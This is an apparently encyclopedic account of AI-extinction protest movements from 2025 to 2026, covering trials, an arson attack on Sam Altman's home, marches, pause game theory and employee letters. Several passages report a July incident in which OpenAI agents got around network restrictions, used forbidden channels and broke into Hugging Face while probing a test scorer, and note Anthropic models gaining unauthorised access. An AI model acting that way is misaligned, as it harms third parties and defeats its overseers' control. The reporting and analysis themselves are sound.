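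Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK says that people have described it as the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest, though Reichstadter had been held in jail earlier. Police arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December 2025, allegedly in breach of a court order to stay away, and the county jail was holding him without bond the next day. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that people might one day see Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Unlike Parks, who broke a segregation law that was itself the injustice she opposed, Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws. Her claim depends on the danger being real and on the blockade helping to prevent it.

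The trial brought Stop AI less publicity than the group had hoped. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended the press conference before the trial opened, although the group also streamed the conference online. Kaufmyn's time in jail received more coverage, some of it outside the United States.

Her co-defendants' cases had not reached a verdict when she stood trial. Reichstadter was free by then and spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall. Kirchner had been missing for months, and a warrant for his arrest was outstanding.

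Arrests at OpenAI continued in August 2026. On 10 August, police removed 13 students who had occupied the company's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins calls the occupation a protest against AI, a description that could cover many grievances besides fear of extinction.

### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, who was 27, fell out with Stop AI in November 2025. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought people who become too frightened "just kind of shut down". According to Morgan, Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the change. Members of Stop AI say that he assaulted Hall during the dispute, and Fortune reports that he had suggested giving up non-violence. The group expelled him.

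Stop AI then warned OpenAI and the police that Kirchner might be dangerous. On 21 November, callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told its employees to shelter in place. Kirchner failed to appear in court the same day, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The next day, Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, and that its members still cared about him.

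No attack followed. Kirchner had posted online that he no longer belonged to Stop AI, then disappeared, and he was still missing in July 2026. When Gazetteer SF asked about him before the trial, Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event and asked him to get in touch, saying, "We're worried about you and we really care about you".

The allegations about Kirchner come mainly from people who had just quarrelled with him, and no court has tested them. But Stop AI had no obvious reason to invent them, since the story linked the group to threats of murder just before its members were due in court.

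### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary device, which set fire to part of an outer gate. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he carried out the attack, then went to the headquarters and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt.

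Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college. He was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court papers described in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*, that police say the document also called for killing AI company heads and their investors.

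California charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and other offences. The Indian Express's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* puts the possible sentence at 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20.

Jenkins called the attack an attempt on Altman's life, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and an FBI official said it was planned. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a mentally ill young man to win a billionaire's support. Moreno-Gama's parents said he had never harmed anyone before and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

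He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not yet asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

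Moreno-Gama had some contact with both main American protest groups. He joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that he received "a firm 'yes'" and then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

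Both groups condemned the attack. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington at the time for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She complained that people were smearing her organisation by connecting it to the suspect. OpenAI said it welcomed "a good faith debate" but that violence against anyone had no place in a democracy.

Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", probably thinking of a critical magazine profile of him. He also said that fear about AI was justified and that much of the criticism of his industry was sincere, and he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

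### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the people who spread that fear. She told Fortune that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. In her view, "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if it contains no call for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than people. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence.

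Violence does not follow from the extinction argument alone. Killing the head of a company would leave its staff, computers and competitors in place, and would probably discredit everyone who wanted a pause. An attacker who reasoned from the argument would also have to assume that the act would prevent the harm and that nothing else could, the same claims that make the necessity defence so hard to prove. But Weiss-Blatt's claim is about how frightened people behave, and they may not reason so carefully.

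The document that police say Moreno-Gama was carrying is the best evidence for her view, because it links the alleged attack directly to a fear of extinction. But it is not clear that the fear caused the attack. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, he might have fixed on some other danger had he never heard of this one. One attack is also not enough to calculate a rate, since nobody knows how many people have heard such warnings or how many of them would have turned violent anyway.

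Fortune quotes no study on either side. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that violent metaphors in political speech increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. That fits Weiss-Blatt's idea that the same words can affect a few listeners very differently from the rest. But the evidence is indirect, because a prediction that everyone will die is not a violent metaphor, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

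The prediction also comes from outside the protest groups. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and many researchers unconnected to the protests have given similar warnings. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would also put lives at risk. Weiss-Blatt's objection is stronger against claims that extinction is certain and close, such as Stop AI's old chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die", than against a researcher's estimate of a 10% risk. Speakers could warn of the danger without claiming that extinction is certain. But this might not calm the most committed people, since Kirchner broke with Stop AI just as it was toning down its message.

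Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause as violent. He also warned that ignoring their concerns can fuel resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour. He cited the Luddites, who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message.

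The evidence that such measures work is equally weak, though the two cases suggest they might work when a group knows the person well. The people who raised the alarm about Kirchner had worked with him for months and heard what he was saying, which would have been impossible if he had been acting alone. Moreno-Gama was a stranger on two internet forums. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but after he stopped posting, nobody there could know what he was planning.

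## Larger marches and the demand for a conditional pause, September 2025 to August 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book became a bestseller and made a new case for one step of the extinction argument. Stuart Russell had stressed how hard it is to write down a goal that leaves out nothing important. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers of modern AI do not write goals into their systems, because they "grow" the systems instead of designing them.

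The developers of an AI model can read every number that training sets, but they mostly cannot tell what each one does, whereas a bridge designer can explain what each beam is for. Two systems with different aims can score equally if both aims lead to the same behaviour during training.

The argument's main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them find food rich in energy. But people came to want sweetness for its own sake, and once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, and the difference might show only when the model had new options.

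Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a system trained on human language would learn what people mean, but doubt that training would make it care.

Few people dispute that developers grow their systems, but that alone does not establish the claim in the book's title. Breeders produced tame dogs without knowing anything about genes because they could reject a bad litter and try again, and because no dog could outwit them. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether developers will also be able to correct their mistakes.

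Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, argued in her review, "More Was Possible", that the book's conclusion depends on AI suddenly becoming superintelligent, an assumption the book does little to defend. If systems improve gradually, researchers can study each generation and apply what they learn to the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress does not remove the danger. At some point AI systems go from being unable to defeat humanity to being able to, and methods that worked before that point get their first real test after it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot retrieve for repairs. Max Harms, their colleague at MIRI, made much the same reply to Collier. This argument shows that there must be a first real test, but not that people are likely to fail it, which depends on how closely the last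 safe systems resemble the first dangerous ones. The incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, partly supports both sides. The agents did something their developers had not intended, as the book would predict, but people could still stop them and learn from the incident, as Collier would hope.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Headlines about a "ban" tended to omit the first condition. The second meant that superintelligence would remain prohibited if the public did not want it, even if every scientist thought it safe. People whose main objection was to losing their jobs or their freedom could therefore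 support the statement too.

The signatories held widely different political views. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, an adviser to the Pope on AI, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

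*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gave an early count of 32,214 signatures. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. This total was more than twice the number who had signed the institute's 2023 letter. Signing a web page takes far less effort than marching, so the total is a better measure of how widely people agreed than of how strongly they felt.

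Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required developers to prove their technology safe first. But as long as nobody can prove that, the proposal has the same effect as a ban on superintelligence. It would affect current products much less. Mowshowitz thought any reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development over the next few years. PauseAI wants developers to stop earlier, before they train more capable general models, partly because a developer may not know in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

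### Three marches

Three marches in five months followed the book and the statement, each passing the offices of several AI companies. They were small, and much of the information about attendance comes from the organisers. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* repeats an organisers' estimate of up to 500 for what appears to be the London march. The German left-wing site rf-news, in *San Francisco*, gives a figure for San Francisco in July that falls between the two already mentioned.

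| March (2026) | Route | Organisers | Demand | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | From OpenAI through King's Cross to Google and Meta | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble and others | Company heads should publicly support a pause | More than 300 (PauseAI); up to 500 (organisers, in Platformer) |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, ending in Dolores Park | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | "Dozens" (Campbell); nearly 200 (Trazzi) |
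| San Francisco, 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race, PauseAI, Stop AI, QuitGPT, AI Action and Evitable | Conditional pause | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 350 (rf-news); about 400 (Financial Express) |

In March the event page listed 189 people as having gone, close to Trazzi's figure. But the page took registrations, so this may be the number who signed up.

Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind the previous September, gave extinction as the reason for the March protest. Futurism quotes him as saying that an AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could endanger the human race. One placard read "Your safety plan will fail", and another, reported in exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026), used a pun to call stopping the race "paws-ible".

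Police escorted the July march and closed streets for it, whereas earlier protests outside OpenAI had ended in arrests. A marching band took part, and Trazzi led chants, some obscene, against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. People filmed from balconies and restaurant terraces.

### What each side of the alliance gained

By July, the marchers' slogans included "Survival over profits", "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" and "Stop slop", which refers to low-quality text and images made with AI. Marchers complained about rents, environmental damage and jobs, and some told reporters that they already felt the effects of AI because technology companies in San Francisco had recently begun mass layoffs.

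In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, Ronak Mehta (2026) tried to persuade people who worry about extinction to join this mixed crowd. He warned them that they would meet people who cared about data centres' water use and people who never used AI. He thought this was an opportunity, because many of these marchers would never read the forums where the extinction argument had developed. He also wanted employees of AI companies to come. He admitted that they might look like hypocrites, but argued that they, unlike an artist or a nurse, could say "I'm building them" and still ask for a slowdown.

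The protesters who feared extinction mainly gained numbers and a new audience. In return, they had to accept slogans they might think mistaken and a message that was harder to follow. Mehta expected chants telling AI workers to quit, which could put off the employees he hoped to attract. He also cited work by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who has argued that movements can now assemble a large march quickly without building an organisation that lasts.

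The groups with other grievances got speeches, news coverage and, in London, a meeting after the march modelled on a citizens' assembly. But they conceded more on the demand itself. A halt to new frontier models would leave existing ones in use, so it would not remove low-quality AI content from the internet or lower rents. It might slow data centre construction and protect jobs that only a more capable system could do. Pull the Plug wants the public to decide how AI develops, but a promise between company heads would give the public no say.

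A narrow demand could attract people too. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he came because the organisers had asked for something that could "conceivably be met", and that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. He supported a pause even if the danger was smaller than the most worried marchers believed.

### A promise between two companies

Whether a conditional pause would hold depends on what each company would gain by breaking it. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means the company prefers that outcome after weighing its profits against the danger.

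| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Each gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 or 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 3 or 5, B gets 1 | Each gets 2 |

First suppose that a company gets 3 from racing alone. If A expects B to pause, A gets 4 by pausing too and only 3 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But A still has to believe that B will keep its promise. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will pause, the expected value of pausing is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half. A public promise, which Trazzi's group wants from the company heads, could be enough to raise *p* above that level.

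If racing alone is instead worth 5, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p, always one more than pausing, so A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry this way. A promise alone achieves nothing here, because each company would do better by breaking it.

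The promise can still hold if B is likely enough to detect cheating. Suppose that B has a probability *d* of catching A as soon as it cheats, and that B then starts racing too, which leaves both with 2. Cheating is worth 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*) = 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 A gets by keeping the promise when *d* is above one third, so even fairly poor detection would be enough. A larger prize requires better detection. If racing alone were worth 20, because the winner expected to dominate the world economy, B would have to catch cheating more than about 89% of the time.

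Which case applies depends partly on what company heads believe. One who thinks a superintelligence built in haste would probably kill everyone, including him, has little to gain by building it first, but one who trusts his own company to build it safely and fears what a rival would do with it may prefer to race. Protesters who spread the extinction argument are therefore trying to change what company heads think they would gain by racing, as well as to win promises.

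Real companies also face more than one rival. If one racer can spoil the pause, and each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is about 59%. With ten rivals it is about 35%, too low even in the easier game, where a company needs better than even odds.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

Most proposals for verifying a pause, including PauseAI's, focus on the computing power used for training. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a very strict version in their book, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

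The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a less drastic scheme in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the numbers in the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records came from a declared training run that the rules allowed. The sample can be small. If a company secretly used a tenth of its declared chips for a forbidden run, checking four at random would expose it about 34% of the time, just enough for the game in which racing alone scores 5. Checking 44 would expose it 99% of the time.

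Anyone cheating would therefore do better to use chips that the inspectors did not know about, so the scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Limits on computing power also become less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and research into better methods could continue without using many chips.

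A pause between companies could also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who wants a coordinated slowdown, named this as one obstacle. It is a reason to involve governments even if every company head makes the promise.

### What the companies answered

None of the companies responded directly to the marchers, according to Financial Express, but several of their leaders addressed the idea of a pause. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause, and he replied "I think so". PauseAI and Stop the AI Race both cited this as support, but it was an opinion and fell short of the public commitment Trazzi had asked for.

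Amodei said at the same meeting that he and Hassabis would "figure something out" if they were the only two in the race, as Stop The AI Race (2026) noted in its invitation to the March protest. This sounds like the first game, in which two people who fear the same outcome and trust each other can both pause, but Amodei was worried about the other competitors. The organisers also pointed out that OpenAI's charter included a promise to stop competing if another developer got closer to AGI. They complained that OpenAI had been weakening its safety commitments, and that in February Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause.

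In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to the marchers' demand than any other company. It said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". Sloan thought this passage plainly reflected the spirit of the march's demand. But Anthropic said only what it expected to do, and only once there were systems for checking that rivals had really stopped. That condition is sensible if a developer can gain by racing while its rivals pause, but it meant that Anthropic's statement could not take effect until somebody built those systems.

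Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace AI development. A company may therefore stop briefly on its own when it thinks its systems are unsafe, because it gains less from racing with a model it cannot control.

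### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development deliberately.

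A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison mentioned the letter soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic who had once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

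One estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the letter's signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad that the request was "consensus across labs", but these shares are too small to show that it was. Many who did not sign may have had no strong opinion or not heard of the letter in time. The seniority of the signatories is more impressive than their number.

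The marchers and the employees wanted different things, although news reports could easily make them sound alike.

| | Marchers' demand | Employees' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Heads of AI companies | American government |
| Action requested now | A public promise | Work on tools for slowing down |
| What would stop, and when | Frontier development, once every other major developer credibly stops | Nothing yet |
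| Commitment by those who sign | A promise to pause with the others | None |

In the terms of the game, the marchers asked for a promise to pause, and the employees asked for a way to detect cheating. Neither is enough by itself when a company gets 5 for racing alone. A company that has promised to pause still has a reason to cheat if nobody can catch it, and inspectors are no use until the companies have agreed to stop.

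*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, as saying that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The signatories' own comments were more varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll said the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

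The letter did not mention extinction, though the 22-word statement of 2023 had. Nate Soares thought it played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look bad if they began by promising better commutes. He also doubted that "security measures" could contain a machine that was improving itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vague wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. The 2023 statement had similarly avoided disagreement over what to do, by naming extinction but asking for nothing specific.

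The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected other criticisms. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories asked for an international effort because of this same problem of the untrustworthy rival. Some critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would hold back smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed, said on the same day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

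Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Stopping alone would put a company at a great disadvantage while its rivals continued, so people can refuse to do it without being insincere. The objection is stronger against the company heads than against their staff. A promise to stop if the others do requires no action until they stop, and Amodei could have made one when he signed.

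Employees could also pressure the companies themselves. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a forum post, proposed that researchers pledge to walk away from work that makes AI more capable if others do too, with a website publishing the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not promise to stop work.

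## Mass attention and nationwide walkouts, September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. The fear of extinction, which had brought a few hundred people to a march in July, became national news. Over the eight days after the post, two American senators, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a senior British minister all commented on the dangers of advanced AI.

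Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said his colleagues at Anthropic had, but were trying to build advanced AI first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

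Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the same day. He put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave this admission nearly as much prominence as the resignation.

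Both men said current models could not cause extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. He also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the race to push companies to cut corners. Their statements are good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, especially since Hubinger still worked there and had reason to play down the danger. They are weaker evidence of the danger itself, because they concern systems nobody has built yet.

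People soon combined the two warnings. Foot wrote that people were joining PauseAI after hearing of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". Coxon had given that deadline but no probability. Hubinger had given the 10% figure for the next ten years, as had Geoffrey Hinton that month. A 10% chance of extinction before 2031 would mean more than twice as much risk per year as a 10% chance over ten years.

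On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators inside the companies would make it easier to catch a company that cheated on a pause. The marchers had asked for a promise to stop, however, and admitting evaluators does not commit a company to that.

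### The July incident as evidence

Coxon's warning came two months after AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during tests at OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Yeni Şafak reports that these agents got around network restrictions and communicated through channels they were not supposed to use. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon called such events "warning shots".

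METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the behavior of the OpenAI agents and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This finding supports some steps of the extinction argument but does not affect others.

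| Step in the argument | What the July incident adds |
|---|---|
| AI systems come to exceed people in nearly all intellectual work | Little, since hacking is only one kind of work |
| A capable system ends up with a goal its makers did not intend | Some support, since OpenAI did not want an attack on another company |
| Very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims | Some support, since the agents gained access to outside systems as a means to something else |
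| A system behaves well until it is able to succeed | None, since the agents acted while people could still stop them |
| People lose control and die | None, since people did stop them |

The agents needed no grievance against Hugging Face, so the incident looks much more like the pursuit of an unintended goal than a revolt. But their goal of learning how a scorer works was narrow. Once they had that information, they might have had no more use for anyone's computers, and METR's conclusion does not suggest that they were trying to survive or to collect resources without limit.

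A sceptic can also call the incident a badly run test. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, and poor isolation let them hack the wrong target. If that is the whole explanation, such incidents should become rarer as companies fix their test environments. But if the cause is training that rewards high scores however they are achieved, better isolation will stop the known methods and more capable agents will find new ones. One summer's incidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

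### Downing Street, San Francisco and the Senate

PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, a week after the resignation. It wanted the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. The figure apparently came from PauseAI UK, and nobody seems to have checked it independently.

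"Suddenly the message clicks," Joseph Miller, the group's director, told Foot. He thought a 10% risk of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" if companies did not pause, but he expected people to recognise the danger in time. He argued that a pause would be easier than dealing with climate change, because nobody would have to use less energy. His argument holds for most people, who could keep using existing models, but less so for the companies and their investors, who have paid for data centres in the expectation of better ones.

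On the same day, Louise Haigh, deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. She offered to work with other countries on public safety and national security. Ministers' tone had changed considerably since 2023, when one answered a PauseAI protest by praising a technical standards body, but Haigh did not offer a pause.

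Protests in San Francisco were small despite the surge in attention. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters on 17 September outside a conference held by the software company Salesforce. The next day, a group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) calls the group small but vocal.

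The most ambitious proposal in Washington came before the resignation, on 3 September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI that might lead to it. The bill combined the two demands that had divided PauseAI and Stop AI. Sanders said it was "irresponsible for society" to let companies make their products even more advanced.

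Other Democrats spoke up after Coxon. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Neither senator's remark commits him to supporting the Sanders bill. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

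### What moved the October crowds

On Tuesday 20 October, people across the United States walked out of classes and workplaces to demand a "freeze" on AI. Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the walkouts. KQED, which had a reporter at the San Francisco rally, reported that 50 cities and college campuses took part.

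The fear of extinction was prominent in the campaign's advertising. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page, quotes Hubinger and Coxon first and then Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote two days after the resignation that "ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". The page then accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. It lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Two of the partners, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, had helped organise the July march in San Francisco.

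The people who walked out mostly talked about issues other than extinction. At the Colorado School of Mines, the organiser Genevieve Morrison told Denver7 about students using AI to do their homework, AI's effect on the climate, and computer science graduates entering a job market where demand for them seemed to have fallen. The organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston, according to Boston 25 News (2026), organisers spoke of jobs, privacy and safety, and the head of the state teachers' union called for "Schools, not screens".

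WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* describes students' worries about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants before a person has seen their applications. Before the walkout at Howard University, FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* presented data centres as the main issue, although the organisers demanded a freeze on AI development.

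| Place | Concerns in the local report | Extinction or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (KQED) | Power of technology companies, water used by data centres | Signs did not mention it, but an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke |
| Golden and Denver (Denver7) | Coursework, climate, jobs, data centres | No mention |
| Boston (Boston 25 News) | Jobs, privacy, schools | "Safety", without details |
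| Florida A&M (WTXL) | Surveillance, hiring | "Stronger safety protections" among the national demands |
| Howard (FOX 5 DC) | Data centres | Protection from "catastrophic risks" among the organisers' demands |

Local television reporters interview only a few people, and they may prefer subjects that viewers already know. Nobody surveyed the crowds, so some students may have feared extinction without saying so on camera. Still, the same pattern appeared in five places, which suggests that extinction mattered more in the organisers' appeal than to the people who joined the walkout. A walkout in 50 places is therefore weak evidence of how many Americans would protest over extinction alone.

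Irreplaceable compared its walkout to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, and claimed that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The San Francisco rally in October 2026 was much smaller, with about two dozen people. The freeze campaign is a good precedent for the walkout's demand, because it asked both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time, with each checking on the other. Whether it succeeded is less clear. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze in 1983, but the American government never adopted one, and the two countries first agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed.

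### November's marches

Stop the AI Race returned to the subject of extinction on 14 November with a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen, and the protesters wanted them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. In March, the group had only asked company heads for promises. According to an AFP report on the Greek site Enikos, Michaël Trazzi told the crowd that American or Chinese companies might soon build an AI "so intelligent that it could kill every one of you", and him too.

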